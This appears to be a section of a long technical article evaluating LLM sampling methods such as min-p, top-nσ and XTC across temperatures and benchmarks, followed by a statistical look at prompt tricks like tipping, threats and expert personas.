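La Rosa ran the main comparison on a single inference engine, the program that runs the model. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, found that scores differed across several engines given the same models and prompts, even with greedy decoding. Llama 3.1 8B solved 84.2% of GSM8K in the reference engine and 74.3% in Ollama, and for one model the best and worst engines were 16.6 points apart. Masoudian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, also found that the engine changes which questions a model gets right. Someone comparing min-p in one engine with top-p in another could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of the sampler. To check that the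 main results didn't depend on the engine, La Rosa reran three models in a second one. Between temperatures 0.7 and 1.3, Llama 3.2 3B lost 40 points on GSM8K in the second engine and 38 in the first.

La Rosa also set criteria for calling a model fragile before testing the last four models, three of which met them. A model qualified if raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.3 had any of three effects on either test: its accuracy fell by at least 15 points, the share of outputs that hit the length limit rose by at least 20 points, or the share that stated an answer in the requested form fell by at least 20 points. Without such a rule, a researcher could call a model fragile because truncation had helped it, which would make the conclusion that truncation helps fragile models circular. The second and third criteria don't require an answer key, so users can apply them to their own prompts.

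### Where accuracy fell

The table gives each model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro under plain temperature sampling and the share of its outputs that hit the 1,024-token limit.

| Model | Accuracy at 0.7 | Accuracy at 1.0 | Accuracy at 1.3 | Hit the limit at 0.7 | Hit the limit at 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 38.0% | 10.0% | 11% | 86% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.0% | 33.3% | 3.3% | 10% | 92% |
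| Qwen3.5 9B | 61.3% | 59.3% | 32.7% | 29% | 43% |
| Hermes 3 8B | 46.7% | 36.0% | 27.3% | 0% | 38% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 39.3% | 40.7% | 22.0% | 47% | 68% |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.0% | 42.7% | 27.3% | 0% | 29% |
| Mistral 7B | 29.3% | 34.7% | 20.0% | 1% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.3% | 66.0% | 58.0% | 2% | 9% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 63.3% | 55.3% | 58.7% | 26% | 32% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63.3% | 64.7% | 60.0% | 9% | 20% |
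| Qwen3 8B | 60.7% | 60.0% | 58.0% | 12% | 18% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 48.0% | 47.3% | 47.3% | 13% | 19% |
| Qwen3 4B | 64.0% | 60.7% | 64.7% | 10% | 12% |

The first six models lost 17 to 38 points when the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, and the other seven lost at most 10. Hermes 3 and Llama 3.1 8B share a base model and differ only in their later training, yet Hermes lost half as many points as Llama.

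The six fragile models lost accuracy at higher temperatures because more of their outputs hit the token limit or gave no readable answer. The share of such outputs rose by 26 to 78 percentage points, while the share that finished with a wrong answer fell or stayed flat in all six. To see what such outputs contained, La Rosa had an LLM judge label 152 outputs from four models, without giving it the model name or temperature. Llama 3.1 was the only fragile model among the four. The judge labelled all eight of its over-length outputs from temperature 1.3 as degenerate, meaning that the text had broken down into nonsense, and all eight from 0.7 as coherent reasoning that was cut off by the limit. A higher token limit would therefore have helped at 0.7 but probably not at 1.3.

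Removing the tail prevented much of this. The next table compares MMLU-Pro accuracy at temperature 1.3 with the plain score at 0.7 for the four fragile models tested with every sampler and for two robust ones. Some plain scores differ from those above because La Rosa reran three models and combined several versions of the others.

| Model | Plain, T = 0.7 | Plain, T = 1.3 | Top-p, T = 1.3 | Top-k, T = 1.3 | Min-p, T = 1.3 | Top-nσ, T = 1.3 |
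|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.8% | 7.0% | 16.0% | 26.8% | 39.5% | 48.8% |
| Hermes 3 8B | 42.7% | 26.0% | 38.7% | 34.7% | 46.0% | 38.7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 60.0% | 38.0% | 53.3% | 53.3% | 55.3% | 59.3% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 42.0% | 26.7% | 36.7% | 37.3% | 42.7% | 40.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63.7% | 60.0% | 63.8% | 63.7% | 65.5% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 61.9% | 61.2% | 62.8% | 61.2% | 62.9% | 61.5% |

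For each fragile model, the best sampler brought accuracy back to within six points of its level at temperature 0.7. But on Llama 3.1, top-p recovered only 9 of the 41 lost points. A user who picked one sampler in advance would recover less on average than these best results, since the best sampler could differ between models.

These models can be called "robust" only up to a temperature of 1.3. When La Rosa raised the temperature to 2.0, Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 all collapsed under plain temperature sampling, but none collapsed with top-nσ.

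### Where accuracy held

At temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, truncation made little difference for the six robust models tested with every sampler. Six models, four truncation samplers, two tests and two temperatures give 96 comparisons with plain temperature sampling. The largest gain was 3.3 points. One of the 96 confidence intervals was entirely above zero, while chance alone would produce about two.

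La Rosa calculated the intervals by resampling questions, which means drawing 50 questions at random from the original 50, allowing repeats, and recalculating the difference between two samplers. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences forms the interval. All the outputs for a question stay together, because three attempts at one question give less information than one attempt at each of three questions. If a model always solves the same 30 questions and always fails the other 20, the second and third attempts add no information. The standard error of its 60% score is then 6.9 points, while treating the 150 attempts as independent would give 4.0.

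To bound the largest gain, La Rosa recalculated all 96 differences on each resampled set of questions and recorded the highest. The highest was below 9.0 points in 95% of the sets. This bound is cautious because the highest of 96 noisy differences tends to exceed any true gain. But the study doesn't rule out a gain of a few points, which is as large as the gains claimed in many papers on samplers.

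The study's main weakness is that it used only 50 questions per test. In the first run, Hermes 3 fell from 46.7% to 36.0% on MMLU-Pro between temperatures 0.7 and 1.0, which would have made it as sensitive as Llama 3.1. In the second run it scored 42.7% at both. The MMLU-Pro questions were also all about business, because the test is sorted by subject and La Rosa took the first 50. Another 50 questions from all 14 subjects gave similar results on three models, with Llama 3.1 losing 43 points, Qwen2.5 losing 6 and Gemma 3 losing 7. The study tried only one setting for each truncation sampler, whereas Schaeffer's team tuned the samplers equally. It also measured accuracy but not variety, which is the usual reason for raising the temperature.

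### Coding agents and other long tasks

Two months later, Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, reported much larger differences. They tested 29 models with up to 122 billion parameters on tasks that require reading or writing long texts. Top-nσ did best, although three of the five authors had also worked on the min-p paper.

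In SWE-bench Verified, a model works as an agent, running commands and editing files to fix real software faults. It succeeds only if its fix passes the project's own tests. The other benchmarks in the table cover competition mathematics (AIME and HMMT), structured documents such as tables extracted from web pages (LongProc), and questions about texts of up to 120,000 tokens (LongBench v2). All scores are percentages. The SWE-bench scores are for Qwen3.5 9B on 100 faults, and the others are averages over six models.

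| Test | Temperature | Top-p | Min-p | P-less | Top-nσ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 1.0 | 36 | 35 | 33 | 36 |
| SWE-bench | 1.5 | 1 | 50 | 49 | 45 |
| SWE-bench | 2.0 | 0 | 16 | 50 | 51 |
| AIME and HMMT | 0.6 | 42.4 | 41.7 | 31.2 | 41.2 |
| AIME and HMMT | 1.0 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 33.1 | 39.6 |
| AIME and HMMT | 1.3 | 27.4 | 36.0 | 37.5 | 40.2 |
| LongProc | 0.7 | 31.1 | 30.3 | 31.0 | 29.8 |
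| LongProc | 1.0 | 29.1 | 28.5 | 31.2 | 29.3 |
| LongProc | 1.5 | 13.4 | 23.9 | 30.8 | 28.5 |
| LongBench v2 | 0.7 | 38.8 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 39.4 |
| LongBench v2 | 1.0 | 36.6 | 39.2 | 39.9 | 39.5 |
| LongBench v2 | 1.5 | 25.6 | 36.0 | 39.8 | 38.3 |

Top-p's collapse at high temperatures is far too large to be noise. At temperature 2, agents fixed 51 faults with top-nσ that they didn't fix with top-p, and none the other way round. On 100 fresh faults, three Qwen3.5 models fixed 46, 62 and 53 with top-nσ and none with top-p. The top-p agents failed because commands must be exact. At temperature 1.5, they averaged 6.6 malformed commands per task, compared with 0.08 for the top-nσ agents.

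These results mostly agree with La Rosa's. The samplers score similarly at ordinary temperatures and differ once the temperature is high enough to degrade the output. Even top-nσ's lead of about three points over top-p on LongBench v2 at temperature 1 fits this pattern, because top-p's score there is already two points lower than at 0.7.

In mathematics, however, the choice of sampler mattered even at an ordinary temperature. At 0.6, the stricter sampler, p-less, scored 11 points below top-p. Greedy decoding scored lower still, at 30.6%, because its reasoning often got stuck in a loop. P-less is close to greedy at low temperatures, which probably explains its score. La Rosa could hardly have discovered this from short questions answered with the models' extended "thinking" mode switched off.

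Roush and colleagues used an LLM judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and no human raters to score long-form writing. A second judge, GLM-4.5-Air, gave similar average scores to each combination of sampler and temperature (a correlation of 0.92). Two judges can share a bias, but the worst texts were nonsense, and the same samplers also did better at high temperatures on the tests with fixed answers.

These scores don't show what users gain by raising the temperature. On the first 100 faults, Qwen3.5 9B fixed 51 with top-nσ at temperature 2 and 37 with the best sampler at temperature 1. On the fresh faults, however, it fixed 46 at temperature 2 and 48 with the best sampler at temperature 1. If high temperature doesn't reliably raise accuracy, the reason to use it has to be variety, which the scores don't measure.

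### Whether length explains the difference

Suppose each token has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sending a text permanently off course. La Rosa's GSM8K answers had a median length of 212 tokens at temperature 0.7, and a text of that length would fail 19% of the time. The failure rate would rise to 33% at 398 tokens, the median for MMLU-Pro, and to more than 99% at 5,000 tokens. This roughly fits La Rosa's results, in which five of the six fragile models lost more on MMLU-Pro than on GSM8K, but the two tests also differ in difficulty and subject.

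Generating longer text isn't enough to reveal differences between samplers. When Roush and colleagues forced ten models to write 16,000 tokens of fiction at temperature 1, the judge's scores fell from about 5 out of 10 to about 2.5 under every truncation sampler. At temperature 2, top-p failed even in short text, scoring 1.0 in the first 1,500 tokens. Length seems to matter mainly between these extremes, where errors are rare enough that a short answer may contain none. A direct test would give the same model the same questions and vary only the length of the answer.

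The amount a model reads has a less consistent effect. Roush and colleagues had models continue novels after reading between 2,000 and 128,000 tokens. At temperature 1.3, the strict samplers scored 1.2 to 1.4 points higher than the looser ones at every length, with no trend. When models searched for facts hidden in novels, the gap grew with length. At temperature 1.5 and a million tokens, models found 75% of the facts with top-nσ and 59% with top-p, but at temperature 1 the samplers were about level at every length.

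The number of tokens a sampler keeps explains more. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increased the median number kept from 2 to about 90,000 for top-p and from 1 to 14 for min-p, while the median for top-nσ stayed at 1. To test whether the extra tokens caused the damage, Roush and colleagues used temperature 1 to choose which tokens to keep, then applied the higher temperature. At temperature 3, this raised min-p's average quality score from 1.1 to 4.6, the same as at temperature 1. Top-p improved only from 1.0 to 2.6, because it sometimes keeps many poor tokens even at temperature 1.

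The results also depend on the model. Gemma 4 31B fixed 49% to 55% of the fresh faults at temperature 1.5 under every sampler. At that temperature, top-p still kept a median of one token in Gemma's long texts, compared with at least 28,000 for three other models. Roush and colleagues suspect that a cap on Gemma's scores causes this, but they didn't test it.

### Stating where a gain holds

A statement such as "top-nσ beats top-p" is more useful if it includes the model, task and temperature. For example, Qwen3.5 9B fixed 36 of 100 software faults with either sampler at temperature 1, but at temperature 2 it fixed 51 with top-nσ and none with top-p. Someone running the same model at its default temperature can see from this that switching is unlikely to help, and someone running Gemma can see that the result may not apply.

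A comparison of sampling methods should report at least the model, task and temperature, and sometimes these aren't enough. Nguyen et al. and La Rosa both tested a Mistral 7B model on GSM8K at temperature 1. Min-p beat plain temperature sampling by 13 points in Nguyen et al.'s study but trailed it by 2 in La Rosa's. Nguyen et al. gave the model eight worked examples, while La Rosa gave it none, and the two studies may have used different versions of the model. Either difference, or both, could explain why the results disagree.

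## XTC: a hobbyist's sampler later tested with blinded raters

XTC, short for Exclude Top Choices, discards likely tokens, unlike the samplers compared so far, which all discard unlikely ones. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, writing as p-e-w (2024), proposed it in *Exclude Top Choices (XTC)* to make a model's stories less clichéd, and supported the proposal with a single prompt. Two years later, he and four other researchers tested XTC on many prompts. Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026) report in *XTC* that blinded raters usually found stories written with XTC more creative than the same model's ordinary ones.

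### How XTC chooses tokens

Temperature and truncation never change the order of the tokens that survive, so a model's most predictable phrase stays the most likely one. In p-e-w's example, a model that has written "shivers down her" might give "spine" a probability of 71% and "back" 12%. XTC sometimes removes "spine". It has two settings, a threshold (usually 0.1) and a probability (usually 0.5), and it works as follows at each step:

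1. Find every token whose probability is at least the threshold.
2. If there are fewer than two, change nothing.
3. Otherwise, act with the set probability, and change nothing the rest of the time.
4. When acting, remove all the tokens found in step 1 except the least probable of them.
5. Rescale everything that is left, including the tokens below the threshold, to add up to one.

For the five words that could follow "The cat slept on the", the usual settings give these probabilities:

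| Word | Before XTC | When XTC acts | Average over both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| sofa | 50.0% | – | 25.0% |
| floor | 24.0% | – | 12.0% |
| bed | 12.0% | 46.2% | 29.1% |
| roof | 8.0% | 30.8% | 19.4% |
| piano | 6.0% | 23.1% | 14.5% |

"Sofa", "floor" and "bed" reach the threshold, so when XTC acts, it removes "sofa" and "floor" and keeps "bed". "Roof" and "piano" are below the threshold, but their combined share also rises, from 14% to 54%. In a real vocabulary, the tokens below the threshold include nonsense, so p-e-w recommends running min-p first.

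XTC leaves near-certain tokens alone. If one token has more than 90% of the probability, no other can reach 10%, so step 2 stops the process. LostRuins, the developer of the program KoboldCpp, pointed out that XTC does act when one token has 85% and another 11%. The 85% token might be the right answer to a sum. p-e-w later told another user that a token with a 10% chance is a sensible option almost by definition, and that if choosing it derails the model, the model could derail without XTC anyway. It could, but at the usual settings XTC raises the chance of picking the second token in LostRuins's example from 11% to 42%.

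### The evidence in the pull request

p-e-w posted XTC on 18 August 2024 as a pull request, which is a request to add code to someone else's project. The project was text-generation-webui, a program for running language models at home.

The demonstration used a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters and a prompt about a wizard who is losing his magic. p-e-w posted one story from min-p alone, one from min-p at temperature 1.5 and one from min-p with XTC. This was more careful than most demonstrations. p-e-w said that each story was the first generated with its settings, and the story at temperature 1.5 was a control for the possibility that any increase in randomness would work as well.

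Still, p-e-w knew which setup had produced each story when calling XTC's "clearly the best overall". If the three setups were equally good, even an impartial judge would pick XTC's story a third of the time. One point in its favour was its setting, "Eldrida" rather than "Eldoria", a name that language models use far too often. p-e-w could easily have tested whether XTC makes that name less common by generating 100 stories with each setup and counting how many used it.

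LostRuins asked whether raising the temperature after removing the poor candidates would have a similar effect. If four sensible words remain, a high temperature gives each a nearly equal chance. When XTC acts and all four words reach the threshold, it always picks the least likely one, so a user who regenerates a reply several times might see less variety. p-e-w had tried the high-temperature approach many times and found that it either locked in the top one or two candidates or let the text derail. p-e-w wrote that the best way for LostRuins to be convinced was to try XTC.

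### What users reported

Other users tried XTC, and several loved the writing. One, who ran a model with 123 billion parameters, found that it improved creative writing "dramatically" but made the model "much dumber", with mistakes such as "He got out of the car and drove off." Others complained that replies were far too long.

p-e-w saw no such problem in several thousand messages from four smaller models, and argued that XTC couldn't cause behaviour that wasn't already fairly likely without it. Again, the frequency matters. Suppose that a model reaches a natural stopping point and gives the token that ends the reply a probability of 60%, and some other word 15%. XTC removes the ending token half the time, so the chance of stopping there falls from 60% to 30%. If the reply has three such points, the chance of running past all of them rises from 6% to 34%. The complaints were therefore plausible,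 though nobody had counted how often it happened.

The project's maintainer exempted line breaks and the ending token from removal, and merged the code on 28 September. KoboldCpp (2024) had already included XTC in a version whose files date from 30 and 31 August. Its release notes, *Kobo's all grown up now*, suggest a threshold of 0.15.

MaggotHATE (2024) proposed a version for llama.cpp on 4 October in *sampling : add XTC sampler*, and the maintainers merged it on 15 October. The reviewers mostly discussed whether the code was correct. A few people gave their impressions of its output, but nobody reported measuring its quality. llama.cpp leaves XTC off by default, so its inclusion shows only that the maintainers considered it worth offering. The llama.cpp version did not exempt line breaks or endings, because MaggotHATE hadn't run into the problem. The same XTC settings can therefore produce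 different text in the two programs.

LostRuins wrote in September 2024 that hundreds of people were using XTC "to great success", and in *Exclude Top Choice takes VS repetition penalty*, Capriolo (2026) liked it as a remedy for repetition. p-e-w had been more cautious, refusing users' requests for extra settings partly because it is hard to tell when output is better. p-e-w warned that any perceived improvement "might be little more than noise", a concern that could also apply to XTC's two existing settings.

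Impressions could also be right. In *Bug*, the llama.cpp user justinsteven thought "the vibe was off" in text that XTC was supposed to have altered. The user added a line of code to print a message whenever XTC ran, and no message appeared. The impression was a good reason to investigate, and the missing message confirmed that llama.cpp was skipping XTC at a temperature of 0. Anyone who had compared its output with and without XTC at that temperature would have been comparing greedy decoding with itself.

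### Measuring variety

Weidmann and colleagues first measured how varied the text was. They gave Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, 24 creative prompts and generated eight texts per prompt under each condition. Their measures include the following:

- Distinct-2 is the number of different two-word sequences in a text divided by the total number of two-word sequences. "The cat saw the cat" has four such sequences, of which three are different, so it scores 0.75.
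- The repeat trigram rate is the share of three-word sequences that occur more than once in a text.
- Self-BLEU-4 measures how many sequences of up to four words the texts for one prompt have in common.
- Embedding distance compares the texts' meanings. A program converts each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

Distinct-2 and the repeat trigram rate describe variety within one text, so only the other two measures cover diversity between texts. The table gives some of the results and lists XTC's probability before its threshold.

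| Condition | Distinct-2 (higher is more varied) | Repeat trigrams (lower) | Self-BLEU-4 (lower) | Embedding distance (higher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, T = 1.0 | 0.609 | 0.094 | 0.273 | 0.291 |
| Plain, T = 1.3 | 0.742 | 0.054 | 0.191 | 0.356 |
| XTC 0.5 / 0.1 | 0.658 | 0.071 | 0.225 | 0.293 |
| XTC 0.75 / 0.05 | 0.770 | 0.038 | 0.152 | 0.352 |
| XTC 0.75 / 0.05, T = 1.3 | 0.841 | 0.027 | 0.113 | 0.448 |

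At the settings p-e-w recommended, XTC made the wording more varied but hardly changed the embedding distance. This doesn't fit well with p-e-w's report that regenerated messages were often "completely different", although embeddings are a crude measure of how different two stories are. The stronger setting increased the distance about as much as raising the temperature to 1.3 did. LostRuins's worry that XTC would make repeated attempts more alike was unfounded for this model, at least at the settings in the table.

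With a probability of 1.0 and a threshold of 0.1, XTC had a Distinct-2 of 0.689 and beat plain sampling at temperature 1.0 on all 24 prompts. Weidmann and colleagues report gains of 11% to 15% on four models. For one of these models, DeepSeek R1 14B, they report 13.6%, but their averages of 0.615 and 0.751 imply 22%, so one of these figures is probably wrong.

They also ran a separate test of whether XTC's exact rule matters. Removing only the most probable token raised Distinct-2 from 0.307 to 0.434, while the published rule, which removes all but the least probable eligible token, raised it to 0.494. The two versions differ only in how many tokens they remove, so this controlled comparison shows that the published rule gives more varied wording.

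More varied wording isn't necessarily better, since a list of random words would get a nearly perfect Distinct-2 score. Roush and colleagues found another example when they tested DRY, an earlier method by p-e-w that penalises repeated phrases. At temperature 1, DRY cut the share of long stories that ended in a repetitive loop from at least 95% to between 27% and 38%, but an LLM judge's quality scores changed by no more than 0.2 points out of 10.

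### Scores from two LLM judges

Weidmann and colleagues had two LLM judges from different companies score the quality of the Gemma texts from 1 to 5, with the sampling method hidden. The table shows how XTC at 1.0 / 0.1 changed the scores relative to plain sampling at temperature 1.0, with 95% intervals.

| Criterion | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | −0.09 (−0.41 to 0.23) | +0.05 (−0.15 to 0.28) |
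| Creativity | +0.09 (−0.18 to 0.36) | +0.39 (0.11 to 0.65) |
| Avoiding repetition | +0.45 (0.14 to 0.77) | +0.51 (0.22 to 0.78) |
| Variety of words | +0.23 (0.00 to 0.45) | +0.28 (0.04 to 0.50) |

Both judges found less repetition, and neither found a clear change in overall quality. Weidmann and colleagues say the judges agree on the direction of every effect, but they disagree on the direction for overall quality. With 24 pairs, the test could have missed a moderate loss of quality, since the interval for Claude Opus extends to −0.41.

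The results varied between models. On Llama 3.3 70B, Claude Opus's ratings showed a significant gain in creativity. On Gemma 3 12B, they showed none with XTC at 0.75 / 0.05, and when the temperature was also raised to 1.3, fluency fell by 0.67 points. On the larger Gemma model, that combination scored best on every measure of variety, so someone who tuned XTC by those measures alone might choose a setting that makes a smaller model's writing worse.

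### What the blinded raters preferred

For the human study, Weidmann and colleagues drew 100 combinations of a writing prompt and a modifier, such as a genre or tone, from a public set with 33 base prompts. Gemma 3 27B wrote one response to each with plain sampling at temperature 1.0 and one with XTC at 1.0 / 0.1. They recruited 150 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. Three workers compared each pair for creativity and for quality without knowing which method had produced which text, and the two texts appeared in random order.

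On creativity, 62.3% of the votes favoured XTC, 21.0% favoured plain sampling and 16.7% were ties, which matches 187, 63 and 50 votes out of 300. Excluding ties, XTC won by about three to one, with 75% of the votes. Its lead is much stronger than it looks from the 62.3% alone, because an even split with the same number of ties would have given each method only about 42%.

Weidmann and colleagues report a p-value below 0.0001 from a binomial test, but don't explain how the test handled ties or whether it counted the three votes on each pair as independent. The votes weren't independent, because raters of the same pair tended to agree (Fleiss' kappa was 0.58, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

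Chance is a poor explanation for the preference for XTC, even if the votes were far from independent. If the three raters of a pair always agreed, the 300 votes would count as only 100 independent ones. XTC would then have won about 62 of 83 comparisons, excluding ties, with a p-value of about 0.00001. If all the pairs from the same base prompt also agreed, there would be only 33 independent observations. Excluding ties, XTC would then have 21 wins out of about 28, with a p-value of about 0.01.

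On quality, XTC tied or won in 84.4% of comparisons. That is less impressive than it sounds because it counts ties as successes. If two methods were identical and half the votes were ties, each would tie or win 75% of the time. But Weidmann and colleagues report a significant preference for XTC on quality as well (p < 0.001), so the raters gave no sign that the extra creativity reduced fluency.

This study avoids a weakness of the min-p ratings, in which everyone read the same few stories. With 100 different pairs, a few lucky stories can't decide the result. The study also estimates how often readers prefer XTC when they don't know which text it produced. Two years of favourable reports couldn't provide that estimate, because users knew when XTC was on, chose their own prompts and settings, and could switch it off without telling anyone if they disliked it.

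The people who ran the study had an interest in its outcome. Weidmann invented XTC, and two of the other authors, Roush and Shwartz-Ziv, had also worked on the min-p paper. According to a footnote, one author proposed XTC and another designed and ran all the experiments, so the roles were separate, but the test wasn't independent. Blinding keeps the authors' hopes from influencing the votes, but those hopes could still influence the choice of model, settings and baseline.

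The raters read text generated with an XTC probability of 1.0, at which XTC acts whenever at least two tokens reach the threshold. p-e-w had recommended 0.5, so the study doesn't show how strongly readers would prefer XTC at the setting most users would start with.

### XTC and temperature at equal diversity

The study's main weakness is its baseline, plain sampling at temperature 1.0. XTC made the text more varied, so the raters may have liked the variety rather than XTC's way of producing it. A higher temperature also adds variety. Gemma's Distinct-2 was 0.609 at temperature 1.0 and 0.742 at 1.3, so a temperature of roughly 1.2 should match the 0.689 of the XTC setting that the raters saw. This would have been a strong baseline, because a smaller Gemma 3 model lost little accuracy even at 1.3 in La Rosa's tests. Without that comparison, the human study shows that XTC improved on a default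 setting, but not that it is better than adjusting the temperature.

Weidmann and colleagues did match diversity in a test of instruction following. They ran Llama 3.3 70B on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words.

| Condition | Gain in Distinct-2 | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, T = 1.0 | – | 81.2% |
| XTC 0.25 / 0.1 | 8.0% | 80.8% |
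| XTC 0.5 / 0.1 | 13.5% | 79.5% |
| Plain, T = 1.15 | 14.0% | 72.4% |

For nearly the same gain in variety, XTC lost 1.7 points and the higher temperature lost 8.8. XTC's rule offers a good explanation, because it leaves near-certain tokens alone, including many that an instruction depends on, while a higher temperature makes every token less certain. This is the best evidence that XTC does something temperature can't, and it comes from the setting p-e-w recommended.

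The evidence is incomplete. The paper gives no confidence intervals for these scores because the detailed results were still on another machine. The higher-temperature run also used no truncation, and min-p or top-nσ might have prevented much of the loss. The test used a different model and a milder XTC setting than the human study, so it can't show that the text the raters preferred would have followed instructions equally well. To find out, researchers could have raters compare XTC at 0.5 / 0.1 with a higher temperature plus min-p, matched for diversity, and run IFEval on the same model with both setups.

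The complaint from users that their models became "dumber" has some support on tasks that need exact output. Weidmann and colleagues found that XTC significantly reduced the share of working code when its probability exceeded 0.15, and they put the safe limit for extracting structured data at 0.20. The usual setting of 0.5 is well above both, so someone who uses one model for stories and code should switch XTC off for the code.

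## Tips, threats and expert personas: prompt tricks tested over many questions

Changing a sampler takes software that exposes the setting, but anyone can change a prompt. Users have shared many phrases that supposedly make a chatbot answer better. Some of the best known offer the chatbot a tip, threaten it, or tell it to act as an expert.

The advice to offer ChatGPT a tip began in late 2023, when the programmer Theia Vogel joked online about ChatGPT asking for one and another user wondered whether tipping would improve its work. Mauran reports in *ChatGPT gives longer responses if you 'tip it $200'* that Vogel took a coding request, added a refusal to tip, an offer of $20 or an offer of $200, and repeated the experiment five times. Search Engine Journal reported that, compared with the plain request, answers were 2% shorter with the refusal, 6% longer with $20 and 11% longer with $200.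 The refusal was a sensible control, because it also adds a sentence about money. But a longer answer isn't necessarily a better one, and Vogel tried only one request.

The best-known claim about threats came from Google co-founder Sergey Brin, who said on a podcast that "all models tend to do better if you threaten them". Windows Central's *I'm going to kidnap you* quotes the remark, which includes a sample threat but no results.

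*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) cites a popular Reddit guide from June 2023 that recommended "Act as a {role}". It also reviews 21 papers that used personas (assigned roles or identities) to improve a model's performance. Fifteen tested only OpenAI models, and some did not include a prompt without a persona as a control.

### "Please" and "I order you" on 198 questions

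In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested polite and commanding prompts on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They asked each model the 198 science questions of GPQA-Diamond 100 times with each prompt. One prompt began "Please answer the following question" and another "I order you to answer the following question". They set the temperature to 0, but many answers still varied from run to run.

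They then counted the questions a model got right in all 100 runs, in at least 90, or in at least 51. The table gives differences in percentage points, with 95% intervals. The last column compares the benchmark's standard prompt, which tells the model how to format its answer, to the same prompt without that instruction.

| Model | Correct runs required | "I order you" minus "Please" | Format instruction minus none |
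|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 0.0 (−4.0 to 4.0) | 8.6 (4.0 to 13.6) |
| GPT-4o | 90 | 3.5 (0.0 to 7.1) | 5.6 (0.0 to 11.1) |
| GPT-4o | 51 | 4.0 (0.0 to 8.1) | 1.5 (−4.5 to 7.6) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 1.5 (−1.0 to 4.0) | 12.1 (5.6 to 18.2) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 90 | 0.5 (−2.5 to 3.5) | 10.1 (4.0 to 16.2) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51 | −6.6 (−11.1 to −2.0) | −1.5 (−7.6 to 4.0) |

The six comparisons between "Please" and "I order you" give weak support for politeness. Only one is significant, a 6.6-point lead for "Please" on GPT-4o-mini. Other figures in the same report imply that this lead was 4.0 or 5.6 points, and "I order you" scored higher on GPT-4o at the same standard.

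The differences on single questions were much larger. On GPT-4o, one wording beat the other by 61 points on one question and trailed it by 63 on another. If wording made no difference, the largest gap among 198 questions would typically be no more than about 20 points, so chance can't explain these two. Server conditions might explain part of them if the two prompts ran at different times. A second batch of 100 runs with "Please" could be used to measure this effect. Meincke and colleagues list the ten largest differences in each direction. These 20 differences nearly cancel out, changing the average over all 198 questions by only 0.4 points.

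A likely reason is that any added phrase slightly changes the next-token probabilities. When two options have nearly equal probabilities, a small change can determine which one the model outputs, and a polite phrase has no particular tendency to favour the correct one.

*The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (2026) came closer to testing threats. It reports that angry sentences changed accuracy by −0.1% and encouraging ones by +2.2%, and concludes that the benefit for factual accuracy "remains uncertain". Neither study offered money or threatened violence, so both are only indirect evidence about Vogel's tips and Brin's threats.

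### A trick that works on one question

Suppose that a trick changes a model's accuracy on ten questions as follows, and that each percentage is the model's true success rate.

| Question | Plain prompt | With the trick | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80% | +60 |
| 2 | 45% | 75% | +30 |
| 3 | 60% | 70% | +10 |
| 4 | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 6 | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| 7 | 50% | 40% | −10 |
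| 8 | 70% | 45% | −25 |
| 9 | 85% | 55% | −30 |
| 10 | 75% | 40% | −35 |
| Average | 60.5% | 60.5% | 0 |

Someone who tests only question 1, a hundred times with each prompt, will see accuracy rise by about 60 points, with a 95% interval of about ±11. The improvement is real and will recur in repeat tests of question 1, but it is a mistake to expect the same improvement on other questions. Someone who tests only question 10 will find, just as reliably, that the trick lowers accuracy. If people post only their successes, the trick will seem to readers to work every time.

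### More runs or more questions

Two sources of variation affect the measured average effect of a trick. The model's answers vary between runs of the same question, and the trick's true effect varies between questions. With Q questions and R runs of each question with each prompt, the standard error of the average effect is

SE = √(σ_q² / Q + σ_r² / (QR))

Here σ_q is the standard deviation of the trick's true effect across questions, and σ_r is the typical chance difference between one run with the trick and one without. In the ten-question example, σ_q is about 29 points and σ_r about 56. The table shows four ways to allocate 1,000 runs per prompt to questions like these.

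| Questions | Runs of each question | Standard error in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 29 |
| 10 | 100 | 9.3 |
| 100 | 10 | 3.4 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2.0 |

More runs shrink only the second term in the formula. With a single question, even a million runs would leave a standard error of 29 points, because they would measure the effect on that question precisely but give no information about the others.

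*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the two sources in the same way, but also shows that extra runs can be worthwhile. In paired comparisons of models on the same questions, Wang found that the variation between runs was usually the larger of the two. On HumanEval's 164 programming tasks, averaging over many runs reduced the smallest difference a paired test could detect from 8 points to between 2 and 4. In the example above, ten runs instead of one on 100 questions would reduce the standard error from 6.3 to 3.4 points, but no number of runs could bring it below 2.9.

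Results also vary with the wording of the trick. A test of one threat on 1,000 questions measures only the effect of that wording, and another threat might do better or worse. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) therefore treats questions, wordings and runs as separate sources of error. To reduce the error from wordings, for example, a researcher has to average over more wordings.

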